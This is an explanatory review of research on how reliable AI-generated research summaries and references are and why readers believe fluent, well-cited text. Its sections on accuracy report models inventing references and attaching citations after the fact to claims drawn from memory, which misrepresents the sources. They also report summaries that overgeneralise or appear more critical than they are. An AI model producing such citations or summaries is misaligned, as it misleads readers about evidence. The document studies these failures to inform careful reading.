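# How people judge the reliability of AI-generated research summaries and references

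## Summaries, references and what it means to trust them

Researchers and students now learn about much of the scientific literature from text written by language models, programs that have learned from a very large body of text to produce new text piece by piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar products that run on language models. Someone who asks such a product about a drug or a teaching method usually gets two things to judge, either of which can look right when it is wrong: a *generated summary*, which is a passage that reports the content of one or more scholarly works, and a *generated reference*, which is a bibliographic entry or link that the model supplies as a source.

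Readers relied on summaries long before machines wrote them. As Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM or Human?*, readers use the abstract to decide whether to read a paper, so for many it is the only part they see. The Institute for Scientific Information's *Citation and Social Behavior* (1989), an essay on why scholars cite, draws on a librarian's 1945 description of a citation as "a link in the chain of evidence", whose source should be clear enough for anyone to verify the statement. According to the essay, references also credit the owner of an idea, persuade readers by putting recognised authorities behind a writer's claim, and, once widely used, serve as shorthand, with a name and a year standing in for a whole method. A reference can persuade or serve as shorthand even if nobody opens the source.

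Readers assume that a cited work exists and supports the claim, and they rarely check, according to *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). That trust was somewhat misplaced even when humans did all the citing. In *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?* (Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield, 2025), 2,648 authors each judged a real citation of their own work, and about one in six of those citations did not properly support the statement it accompanied.

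### How a model produces a summary or a reference

A model without a search tool cannot look up references. Training gives it billions of numerical parameters, which make some continuations of a text more probable than others. People usually call what these parameters encode the model's "memory". When a user asks for a reference, the model produces a probable surname, title and journal, and the rigid format of a bibliography makes the result look complete.

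*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) gives an example of a *fabricated reference*, also called a "hallucinated" or "ghost" citation. GPT-4.1 was asked for recent papers on a marketing technique that sorts customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. It cited a 2010 article by four authors, with a journal, volume and page range, but the article does not exist. The model took some of the surnames, the opening of the title and the name of the journal from separate real publications and made up the rest.

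In Niimi's sample of 100 computer-science references, the match with the true record improved as a paper's citation count rose, and above roughly 1,200 citations the model reproduced entries almost word for word. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, tested nine openly available models and found that all of them got author names wrong far more often than titles or years. A reader who recognises a title therefore can't assume that the names listed with it are correct.

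Models produce summaries in the same way, except that the user often supplies the source. If the user pastes in the full paper, the summary's wording depends on that text as well as on the model's training. Otherwise, it depends only on the request and the training. Akpinar and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write medical abstracts from only titles and cues about journal style.

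A *retrieval-grounded system* searches for documents and then writes an answer from what it found. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) observes that search is now standard among the major providers, and that each also sells a "deep research" mode that writes long reports with links. These companies keep the workings of their systems private, so *OpenScholar* (2024), which documents an open system for questions about scientific papers, is a better guide to the steps. As *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) describes it, the OpenScholar program collects 100 passages whose meaning is close to the question and ranks them. The model drafts an answer that cites the best passages, writes up to three comments on the draft, searches again if evidence is missing, and revises. Finally, the system adds citations to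 any statements that still need a source.

In that last pass, the sentence is written before its source is found, and this can also happen unplanned. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model also used the document to produce the statement. A model can answer from memory and then attach whichever retrieved passage agrees.

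Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether models take their claims from the retrieved passages or from memory. They took a fact, typically a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages, changed it to a false one throughout the passages, and asked again. A model that relies on the passages should now give the false date, so one that repeats the true date must be using memory. Across six fairly small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the testable claims came from memory. In the four larger models, at least 89% of the claims from memory still carried a citation. The rates depend on how far the false date is from the true one. For one model, the rate was 4.6% when the date was a few years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. Still, Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found a similar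 rate of about one unfaithful citation in seven on questions drawn from Wikipedia.

How much this should worry readers depends on what they want. A reader who opens the source and finds the claim there has confirmed it, however the model arrived at it. But readers who take a link as proof that the answer came from that page will sometimes be wrong. Rao and colleagues also found that search-equipped systems gave some web addresses that had probably never existed.

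### Three questions about a reference

Readers can check whether a cited work exists, whether the reference gives its details correctly, and whether the work supports the claim. People conflate these checks when they call a reference "fake" or "real", but a reference can pass one and fail another.

Suppose a student reads in a generated summary that a twenty-minute nap after a lesson doubles the number of new words pupils remember a week later. The source is Hartmann and Osei, "Napping and vocabulary retention in primary schools", *Journal of Classroom Sleep*, 2019. This example is fictitious, including the claim and the paper.

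**Existence.** The student searches for the exact title, then looks for the journal, and finds nothing either time. This takes a few minutes and strongly suggests fabrication, but it doesn't prove it, because no database covers everything. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, searched four large databases for each reference in their test and still labelled the failures "unresolved" instead of non-existent. Settling such cases can take much longer. When Xu and colleagues' software flagged 2,530 references in published papers, 16 people spent about a month checking them by hand and found that fewer than a third were invalid.

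A dead web link may point to a page that has since disappeared or to one that never existed. Rao and colleagues distinguish the two by checking whether the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, ever saved a copy. The archive's coverage is incomplete, so a page it never saved may still have existed.

**Details.** Suppose the search finds a paper with that title, but Hartmann wrote it with Lindqvist, it appeared in 2016 in a different journal, and the digital identifier in the reference opens an article about hospital noise. Comparing the reference with the publisher's record takes a minute or two. Real errors are similar. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a re-audit of references in survey papers about AI, lists 41 real works cited with a faulty identifier, which in 30 cases led to a different work. It also reports a *Nature* feature listed under the name "Jo,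 A.", which most likely came from the credit for the illustrator, Pawel Jońca. Careless harvesting of bibliographic data could produce such errors without anyone inventing anything.

Studies use different conventions to separate references with wrong details from references to works that don't exist. Suppose a reference has the right title but entirely wrong authors. Niimi would count the work as existing because he goes mainly by title, and the software of Xu and colleagues would accept it for the same reason. Mobini and colleagues would class it as unresolved because they require the first author's surname to match. Two studies can report different rates of bad references for this reason alone.

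**Support.** Finally, let every detail be correct. The student has to get hold of the paper, read at least the methods and results, and compare them with the claim. For someone outside the field that can easily take half an hour, and longer if the paper sits behind a paywall. The grades in *Understanding before verifying* (2026) fit what might turn up:

- The paper concerns napping and mood, and never mentions vocabulary. It is unrelated.
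- Pupils who napped remembered fewer words. The paper contradicts the claim.
- Adults who napped recalled a few more words the next morning. The paper supports part of the claim, which overreaches on the people, the size of the effect and the delay.
- Pupils who napped did remember twice as many words after a week. The claim is accurate.

An *unsupported citation* refers to a real work that does not support the statement it is cited for. As *SemanticCite* (2025) stresses, software that looks references up in databases cannot catch this error, because the databases list a work's title and authors but not how others have used it. Human judges do not always agree on whether a citation is unsupported, particularly when the discrepancy is small. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) give the example of a paper that mentioned "42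 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients, an error unlikely to overturn a conclusion. They contrast it with a confident statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome that cited sources which never mentioned the condition.

*Verification* covers everything from confirming that a title exists to reading the paper. When someone says they "checked the references", it matters a great deal which they did.

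### Information quality

*Information quality* is the extent to which information is accurate, complete, relevant, current and traceable to its source. A summary can have some of these qualities and lack others. A summary of the napping research might report one study's figures accurately but omit that the effect had vanished after a month. It might be complete up to 2019 but leave out a later failure to repeat the result. It might also be correct in every detail but give the reader no way to trace the information to its source.

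*Fluency*, the ease with which people read and understand a text, is not one of these dimensions, but questionnaires include it because readers can only rate what they can see. Akpinar and colleagues asked 69 people with some background in machine learning or related subjects to rate abstracts, and grouped the answers statistically into trust, clarity, comprehensiveness, engagement and conciseness. The items cover whether the abstract has clear language, summarises the results, or "presents logical and plausible information". A person can answer all of them without having seen the paper. The item on whether the abstract "is of high quality" fell into the same group as the items on whether it is trustworthy. Such ratings measure perceived quality, which a plausible error need not lower.

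### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean a feeling, a property of the thing trusted or an action. Research on automation separates these meanings, largely following Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review prompted by autopilots and ships' navigation systems. They define *trust* as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. *Trustworthiness* is how reliable the thing actually is. *Reliance* is what the person does, which for a generated summary or reference means accepting or using it, with or without checking it.

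Trust influences how much people rely on an AI tool but doesn't determine it, so a questionnaire about trust can lead researchers to mispredict what people do. For example, a student with an hour until a deadline may paste in references she barely trusts, and a careful reviewer may look up every reference from a tool he thinks is excellent.

Crossing what the reader does with whether the output was right gives four outcomes:

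| | Reader accepts | Reader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

*Overreliance* is accepting outputs that are wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting outputs that are right. *Calibrated trust* describes a pattern over many outputs rather than the response to a single one. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how reliable the outputs are.

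A little arithmetic shows why the pattern matters. Say a tool supplies 100 references, of which 80 are sound. A reader who accepts everything makes 80 right decisions and overrelies 20 times. A second reader has heard that one reference in five is bad and throws out 20 at random. On average 16 of those were sound, 16 bad ones stay in, and the number of right decisions drops to 68. His general level of suspicion was exactly right, and it did him no good, because he could not direct it. A third reader looks the references up, catches 15 of the bad ones and wrongly discards three sound ones, which makes 92. Lee and See use the word "resolution" for what the second reader lacked, the ability of trust to distinguish better performance from worse. (The count treats both kinds of error as equally costly. For references they seldom are: a discarded sound source is often replaceable, while a fabricated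 one in print is an embarrassment or worse.)

The table has weaknesses that affect how much to trust experiments that use it. A person may accept right advice only because she already held the same view. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that ten deal with this by recording the person's own answer first, then concentrating on cases where only the person or only the AI was right. This method works for a medical image or a quiz question but transfers badly to references, because hardly anyone has a prior opinion on whether a particular article from 2019 exists. Twenty of the 22 experiments also used lay participants, who may behave quite differently from a researcher reading in her own field.

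Another difficulty is that a summary is rarely entirely right or wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that language models often produce partly correct text, and a reader may sensibly accept one sentence and reject the next. The table also does not account for luck, since someone who accepts a sound reference without checking it is in the same cell as someone who read the paper. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) cites a stricter standard, under which trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it.

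No single kind of evidence covers all this. In one paper, Xu and colleagues tested 13 models, audited the references in 56,381 published papers and surveyed 97 researchers. The test can show how often models invent references, but not whether anyone believes them. The audit finds bad references that got into print, but can't identify who or what produced them. The survey records what researchers say they do. Self-reports are good evidence of people's reasons but poor evidence of how often they do something. In Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, one of 192 respondents put their trust at 100% when an error would not matter and at 70–80% when it would. That answer helps show how people think, but it is little evidence of what that person checks. Observing people at work gets closer to behaviour, though usually with few participants. To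 find out whether a feature of a text changes readers' judgement, researchers need a controlled experiment that varies only that feature, such as the number of references or *disclosure* (telling readers that AI wrote or edited the text). Individual cases can establish that a failure happens and how, but not how common it is.

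## How accurate generated summaries and references are

The reliability of a generated reference depends largely on whether the system searched for it. In tests from 2026, models answering without searching still fabricated a large share of their references. Tools that search return mostly real sources, but those sources often don't support the sentences that cite them. Generated summaries of a single paper usually capture its main points, but they contain more errors than summaries written by careful humans.

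### Whether the cited work exists

For the GhostCite benchmark, which compares models on identical tasks, Xu and colleagues asked 13 models from 2024 and 2025 for references in 40 areas of computer science. Each request named an area and an example paper and asked for 10, 20 or 30 references. The models returned 331,809 usable references out of the 375,440 requested. For 50.3% of these, the researchers' software found no work with a matching title. The rate was 14.23% for DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1, 50.9% for GPT-5 and 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. These counts are fairly reliable, since the researchers checked 400 of the unmatched references by hand and found that all but eight were invented.

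The rate of invented references also varied widely by subject. Averaged over all models, it was 28.8% in computational linguistics and 80.2% in digital libraries. Claude Sonnet 4 had one of the lowest overall rates, at 21.8%, but it invented 97.2% of its references on digital libraries. The models invented 27.6% of the references they dated to 2000 and 98.8% of those they dated to 2025.

Memory probably explains much of this. Niimi found that models reproduce heavily cited works well and obscure ones badly. A paper published after a model's training ended cannot be in its memory. The real references in GhostCite often repeated the same famous titles. When the researchers repeated their requests to GPT-5, about 51% of its real references repeated a title it had already given, compared with 4% of its invented ones. Asking the same question twice can therefore give a reader a clue to whether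 a reference is real, but only a rough one, since 23% of DeepSeek's invented references also reappeared.

The wording of the requests probably also raised the rates. Models had to return exactly the number of references requested and could not return an empty list, so a model that could recall only six relevant papers had to fill the remaining places some other way. Xu and colleagues treat their rates as a controlled baseline for comparing models, not as an estimate of the rates researchers encounter in practice.

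The models could search the web in half of the runs, but this hardly changed the average share of invented references, which was 52.7% without search and 54.8% with it. GPT-5's share rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in the models' knowledge of the literature and not in how people prompt them. The comparison only weakly supports this conclusion, because they turned on search and step-by-step reasoning together. They also used a third-party service, and they acknowledge that its settings may not match the search that each company builds into its own product. The result is therefore weak evidence about ChatGPT or Gemini as most people use them.

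Newer models give more accurate references from memory, but their references still need checking. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it without web search. They ran the test in April and July 2026. Across all 26 models, 55.4% of the responses named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes, compared with 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. The task may have been unusually hard, because 50 of the passages were published with a fabricated reference, and perhaps no real paper fitted them well. The references the models made up were nearly always different from the published fabrications.

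A low fabrication rate can also mean that a model often refuses to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate in this test, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the requests because it could not supply reliable details. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered, with a fabrication rate of 13.0%. After a refusal, the reader has to search for the reference, but a fabrication may cause more trouble than that, so which model is preferable depends on how carefully the reader checks.

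Mobini and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 an easier task. They showed it the title and abstract of each of 1,000 real papers and asked for 20 relevant references, again without search. The model could choose any relevant works, including famous ones, rather than having to support a particular sentence. At a low setting for "reasoning effort", which controls how much computation the model uses before answering, the researchers could verify 78.3% of the references. At a high setting, they could verify 84.8%, and the share with no acceptable match fell from 12.4% to 6.8%. The rest were possible matches. Results still varied by field, with the average share verified at low effort ranging from 53.3% to 85.6%.

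GPT-5.5 also displays a summary of its reasoning, which may include expressions of doubt or mentions of checking an author's name. Such remarks were much more common at high effort, but within either effort setting, reference lists accompanied by more of them were not consistently more accurate. Readers therefore learn little about a list's accuracy from these remarks, especially when the model has no database to check against.

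Tools with a working search are much more likely to give references that exist. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026) tested the free versions of ChatGPT-5 with web search and of Elicit, Consensus and Scite, three tools built for scientific literature. They asked ChatGPT-5 for 160 references on a pacemaker treatment for heart failure, in lists of ten, checked the results by hand and kept 154 for experts to rate. But when they asked it for long lists on emerging topics, it invented some of the references. As in GhostCite, requests for a fixed number of references on a topic with few papers led to invented ones. A tool that can search also may not do so for every reference.

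Xu and colleagues tested whether one model could check another's references, using 100 entries, half of them valid. The 13 models judged 38% of the entries correctly on average, below the 50% expected from guessing. Only Baidu's ERNIE scored above 50%. It recognised all 50 bad entries but also rejected 44 of the 50 good ones. These were 2025 models using the same third-party search settings, so the result doesn't rule out better checkers, but it shows that a model's verdict of "valid" needs its own evidence, such as a link to the publisher's record.

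The much higher fabrication rates that still circulate come from tests of earlier products. Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, reported rates of 39.6% for GPT-3.5, 28.6% for GPT-4 and 91.4% for Google's Bard. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, report that rates in experiments published between 2023 and 2025 ranged from 19.9% to 91.4%. They caution that such experiments test a model without the authors who catch its errors, so the rates are likely an upper bound on what ends up in finished papers. The same caution applies to the newer tests.

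### Whether the details are right

Even when a model names a real paper, it often gets the authors wrong. Among references whose title and identifier both led to the same real work, Topaz and colleagues found that the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. Typically the model gave the correct first author and invented the others. This error is hard for a reader to notice because the details experts tend to remember (first author, year, journal) are the ones most likely to be right.

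Claude Opus 4.6 found real papers in 77.6% of its responses and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 76.6%. But Opus 4.6 named the authors correctly in 78.7% of those references, compared with 28.7% for Sonnet 4.5. Every detail was correct in 54.6% of all Opus 4.6 responses, the highest rate of any model, and in 48.1% of all GPT-5.5 responses.

Models also gave the wrong identifiers for real papers. One gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and the heart, but with the database number of a paper on orthodontics. Another gave a real title on immunotherapy with an economics paper's identifier. A reader who clicks a link with the wrong identifier might decide that the reference is fake, even though searching for the title would have found the paper. Most of these errors are easy to fix by searching for the title and replacing the model's reference with the publisher's record.

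### Whether the work supports the claim

Search does much less to solve the problem of support. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write reports with web links, then tested each link in three ways. Did it open? Was the page on the same topic as the sentence? Did the page support the facts in the sentence? Results for six of the models give the general picture:

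| Model | Link opens | Page on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The first two columns show what a reader learns from clicking a link and glancing at the page, and almost every citation would pass that check. GPT-5.4 had the best links of the six, but the pages it cited failed to support the claim about half the time.

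The exact percentages in the last column deserve some caution. The judge was a language model, used after people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions. It counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence was uncertain. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, some of which it may not have been meant to cover. For the test of topic, the judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the same limit applied to the test of support, the judge would have missed evidence further down. The questions also covered general subjects, not just research. But these choices applied to every model, so they do not explain why Claude Opus 4.5 did nearly twice as well as GPT-5 Mini.

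Onweller and colleagues found that cited pages supported a smaller share of two models' claims when the models could search more before writing. With two uses of their search tools, the pages supported 78.6% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80.0% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With 150 uses, the figures were 16.7% and 57.9%, although the links still worked and stayed on topic. The researchers suspect that models confuse facts from different pages when they have to combine many of them. Longer searches may also lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Readers could be badly wrong if they trust a report more because it draws on a hundred pages rather than five and so looks more thorough.

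In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced where such errors begin in three open-source deep research systems. In each system, one program condenses the pages a search returns, another writes notes from them, and a coordinating program assembles the report. The researchers compared sentences from each program with the material that program had received.

In Nvidia's AI-Q system, extracts taken from a single document were faulty in 3.8% of cases. Summaries that combined all the documents from one search had mistakes in 62.0% of the sampled sentences, and notes written from those summaries had mistakes in 70.8%. Mistakes here include false statements and lost or incomplete citations. Of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, 84.7% arose in the coordinating program. About 31% of those were claims that the program's material did not support. In the rest, the material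 contained the claim, but the program dropped a citation, gave an incomplete set of citations or relied on a note that had no source.

If the linked page does not contain the claim, the claim may be invented, or it may have come from another page that the report no longer cites, so the reader has to look further before rejecting it. Hirsch and colleagues covered just 20 questions, and their automatic method agreed with human judges on 76% of 50 sentences, so the precise shares could easily change. They also tried telling the coordinating program not to use uncited information and giving it original extracts instead of notes. These changes raised the share of claims with adequate citations by only five percentage points.

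In *Peer-reviewed by human experts*, specialists checked by hand an AI-written review of cross-education, the effect by which training one limb strengthens the other. They found several problems, most of which a count of working links would have missed. Some of the review's 62 citations were to the same work, because the system had found copies on different websites and treated each as a separate source. Two led only to topic pages on a science website, so the specialists couldn't tell which articles the system had used. They also found wrongly cited claims and several sentences with no reference.

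### Whether the source is any good

A cited page can fully support a claim and still be a poor source. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, no current benchmark checks every step from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, put 30 questions to nine chat systems in July 2025 and collected 1,517 references. They gave each reference a total score out of 20 based on how current, relevant, authoritative, accurate and objective it was. ChatGPT and Claude averaged 15.48, and Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS came last with 11.65. One author did the initial scoring and then settled the results with the other, so there is no independent second set of scores to show how much the ratings depend on the rater, and small differences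 between systems mean little. Science was one of five subject areas, alongside sports, politics, geography and literature.

Alibaba's Qwen had the second-highest score for authority, 3.22 out of 4, but the lowest for both relevance and accuracy. The scoring method may partly explain this. The researchers gave references that did not exist the lowest mark for accuracy and relevance, but judged their authority from the details supplied. An invented article in a famous journal could therefore score well on authority, and a reader who relies on the journal's name would also overrate it.

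Retracted papers are another risk because a reference to one can point to a real article, have correct details and fully support the sentence that cites it. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three openly available models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. Without web access, the models classified 82% to 88% of the articles as not retracted. When they correctly identified a retraction, their explanations were often wrong, even if detailed.

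The models rarely mistook a valid article for a retracted one, producing only 28 false claims of retraction when given the titles and abstracts of 34,070 articles in good standing. A retraction warning from such a model is therefore worth following up, but the lack of a warning is little evidence that an article hasn't been retracted. Thelwall tested whether models recognise a retraction when asked about a particular article. He did not measure how often search tools cite retracted work in ordinary answers, which depends on whether the tool checks an article's status before using it.

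### Generated summaries

Summarising a paper the user supplies is easier than finding and combining many papers. In *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles*, Colder Carras, Qureshi and colleagues (2026) compared human and machine summaries of the same 15 publications. A professor, a recent master's graduate and ChatGPT versions 3.5, 4 and 5 each wrote a short annotation of every paper. Two specialists in reviewing evidence then rated all 75 annotations without being told who or what had written them.

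Colder Carras and colleagues found no clear difference in how well the human and ChatGPT annotations captured the main points, but both assessors found errors in more of ChatGPT's. One assessor found no errors in 83% of the human annotations and 64% of ChatGPT's. The other, who was stricter, found no errors in 73% and 36%, and several errors in 7% and 44%. In the discussion, they call the two "comparable" in errors, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

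ChatGPT version 5 described a paper on human papillomavirus when the assigned paper was about disorders of the jaw joint. In six of its 15 annotations, it warned of "selection bias" where the correct term was publication bias. By the first assessor's count, 73% of ChatGPT's annotations commented on both the study's quality and its place in the literature, compared with 27% of the humans' annotations. But the assessors gave credit for such comments even when they were wrong, so a ChatGPT summary can look more critical and better informed than a human's without being so.

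Hiding the source of the annotations worked poorly. The stricter assessor correctly guessed whether a human or ChatGPT had written 71 of the 75, so an existing opinion of ChatGPT could have affected the ratings. The other assessor did little better than chance on the 60 he guessed, but he had generated the remaining 15 himself with ChatGPT-5. Both assessors still found more errors in ChatGPT's annotations than in the human-written ones, although the difference was just short of statistical significance for the more lenient assessor. The main comparison also combines three versions of ChatGPT, two of them used in 2023, so it cannot be used to estimate the error rate of current models.

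Some errors, such as overgeneralisation, are hard to catch by comparing a summary with its source line by line. If a paper reports that adults who napped remembered a few more words the next morning, a summary saying that napping improves memory contains nothing invented but leaves out every limit on the finding. Colder Carras and colleagues cite Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025) among the evaluations that found models stretching statements beyond their original setting. Colder Carras and colleagues had assessors check that each claim in an annotation appeared in the paper, but this check could easily miss overgeneralisation when the paper's introduction or discussion makes the same broad statement.

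Omissions become a larger concern when there are many papers to cover. Di Febo and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for the same number and type of clinical studies as four published systematic reviews had included, and its lists overlapped with theirs by 42%. Yet in the main test, three experts who did not know which tool had found each article rated a median of 90% of ChatGPT-5's articles as relevant. A reader could therefore receive a list of relevant papers and have no sign that important ones were missing.

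OpenScholar, an open system that searches passages from scientific papers before it writes, does better on coverage. Its developers argue in Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) that general-purpose systems often cite irrelevant work or invent sources when users ask for evidence. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*, experts preferred one version's answers to summaries written by PhDs 70% of the time, but preferred ChatGPT's in 31% of comparisons. The researchers attribute OpenScholar's advantage mainly to its greater breadth and depth. Its answers were also much longer, averaging 1,447 or 706 words depending on the version, against 424 for the human ones. Longer answers can cover more of the literature, which helps readers new to a field, but they also contain more sentences to check. Preferring an answer overall also doesn't show that each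 citation supports its sentence.

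## Theories of why readers believe fluent and well-referenced text

A reader of an AI-generated summary can see how well it reads and what it cites, but not how often such summaries are wrong. Psychologists, information scientists, philosophers and economists have tried to explain how people decide to believe a text from what they can see. Their explanations involve ease of reading, marks of authority, trust in the source and the effort of checking. Most of this theory is older than ChatGPT, so applying it to generated text is partly guesswork. The explanations also differ on what would make readers more careful.

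### Ease of reading

*Processing fluency* is the feeling of ease that comes with reading, remembering or other mental work. People use this feeling as evidence, according to *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021). They notice the feeling more readily than its cause, so when a clear typeface makes a statement easy to read, they may attribute the ease to the statement itself. They also interpret ease according to the question they are answering, taking it as a sign of familiarity when deciding whether a sentence is familiar and as a sign of truth when deciding whether it is true.

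In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", some in colours that stood out strongly from the white screen and others in paler colours. The students called the highly visible statements true more often than chance would predict, and the paler ones about as often as chance. The effect was small, around 0.13 standard deviations. Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer argued in a 2009 review that ease of processing has similar effects whatever produces it. The theory depends on that claim to extend a result about coloured letters to well-written prose.

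Later studies have failed to reproduce several of the founding results. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) varied colour contrast in two online studies. People read the high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them true more often. *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements* (Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons, 2019) twice repeated an experiment in which concretely worded trivia had seemed truer than abstractly worded trivia. Henderson's thesis reports no effect larger than the smallest size the researchers had considered worth detecting.

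Alter, Oppenheimer and their co-authors also proposed that difficult text makes people think harder. In their experiment, people solved more trick mathematics problems when the font was hard to read. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, and the benefit disappeared. The average score was 1.43 out of three with the clear font and 1.42 with the difficult one. An awkward layout therefore seems unlikely to make anyone read a generated summary more critically.

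The theory that repetition makes claims more believable has much better support. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. People rated statements they had encountered before as truer than new ones, by about 0.37 standard deviations after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Repetition could also make claims in AI-generated summaries more believable if many summaries repeat them, though these experiments mostly used short statements, not scholarly arguments.

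Believing statements because they are easy to process can be reasonable. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, used Bayes' theorem to show that ease of processing is a reliable cue to truth as long as most of the statements a person has encountered are true. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* makes a similar case for believing repeated statements when their sources are usually right but sometimes make mistakes.

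The theorem also shows what happens when a machine does the writing. Suppose that 70% of statements on some subject are true, and that 60% of the true ones read easily but only 40% of the false ones do. The chance that an easy statement is true is then

(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.78,

so ease has raised it from 70% to 78%. Now suppose a language model makes 95% of both kinds read easily. The same calculation gives exactly 70%, and ease has told the reader nothing. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) puts this in economic terms. Professional-sounding prose used to cost effort and training, which made it a signal of expertise. Models have cut that cost almost to zero, but readers may go on treating the signal as expensive.

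If the theory is right, polish should raise belief in accurate and inaccurate summaries alike. The effect should be larger for someone who compares a smooth summary with a clumsy one than for someone who reads only one, because Schwarz and colleagues report that changes in ease influence people more than a constant level does. The effect should also shrink once readers attribute the smoothness to the machine. In one experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe, people learned to treat easy statements as false after a training phase in which easy statements were always false. Schwarz and colleagues doubt that such lessons carry over to other settings, so people may still trust polished text after years of reading polished errors.

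### Easy science and confident readers

Simplified science texts resemble AI-generated summaries more closely than trivia statements printed in colour do. Lay readers tend to believe a scientific claim more, and to trust their own judgement of it more, when the text is easy to understand. This is called the *easiness effect*. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) describes an early experiment in which non-experts read arguments for medical claims, written either with many technical terms or with everyday words in their place. Readers of the easy version agreed more with the claims, were more confident in their verdicts and felt less need to consult an expert, although the medicine was equally complicated in both versions.

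The effect also appeared with real journalism in *When science becomes too easy*. Alex Fradera, writing for the British Psychological Society, describes its participants as 73 Germans with an average age of 34 and varied education. They were more likely to agree confidently with articles written for the public than with articles written for experts.

Readers may believe fluent text because it is easy to process (processing fluency), or because they mistake a simple explanation for a simple subject. If the second is true, telling them that the subject is complicated should help, and it does, but only partly. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025) tested a stronger remedy, a four-and-a-half-minute video explaining the easiness effect and how to resist it. Its 179 participants, students of subjects other than psychology, watched animated versions of four psychology abstracts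 in either plain or technical language. The plain versions seemed more credible and left viewers more confident that they could evaluate the study, whether or not they had first watched the video about the effect.

Scharrer and colleagues found a limit to this effect. They gave 43 students, all convinced that humans cause climate change, easy and difficult texts for and against that view. Easy wording made claims more convincing only when the students already believed them. A student may therefore be most vulnerable to a readable summary that confirms the argument of her essay. The evidence is inconsistent on whether easy text discourages further reading, which is the main practical worry. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* cites an experiment by Kerwer and colleagues in which people who read plain-language summaries were more interested in the full article than people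 who read the scientific abstracts. That paper's own video study found no difference.

Almost none of these participants had specialist knowledge of the subject. Researchers reading in their own field can compare a summary with what they already know, but outside it they are much more like the students in these experiments. They probably use summaries most when the literature is unfamiliar.

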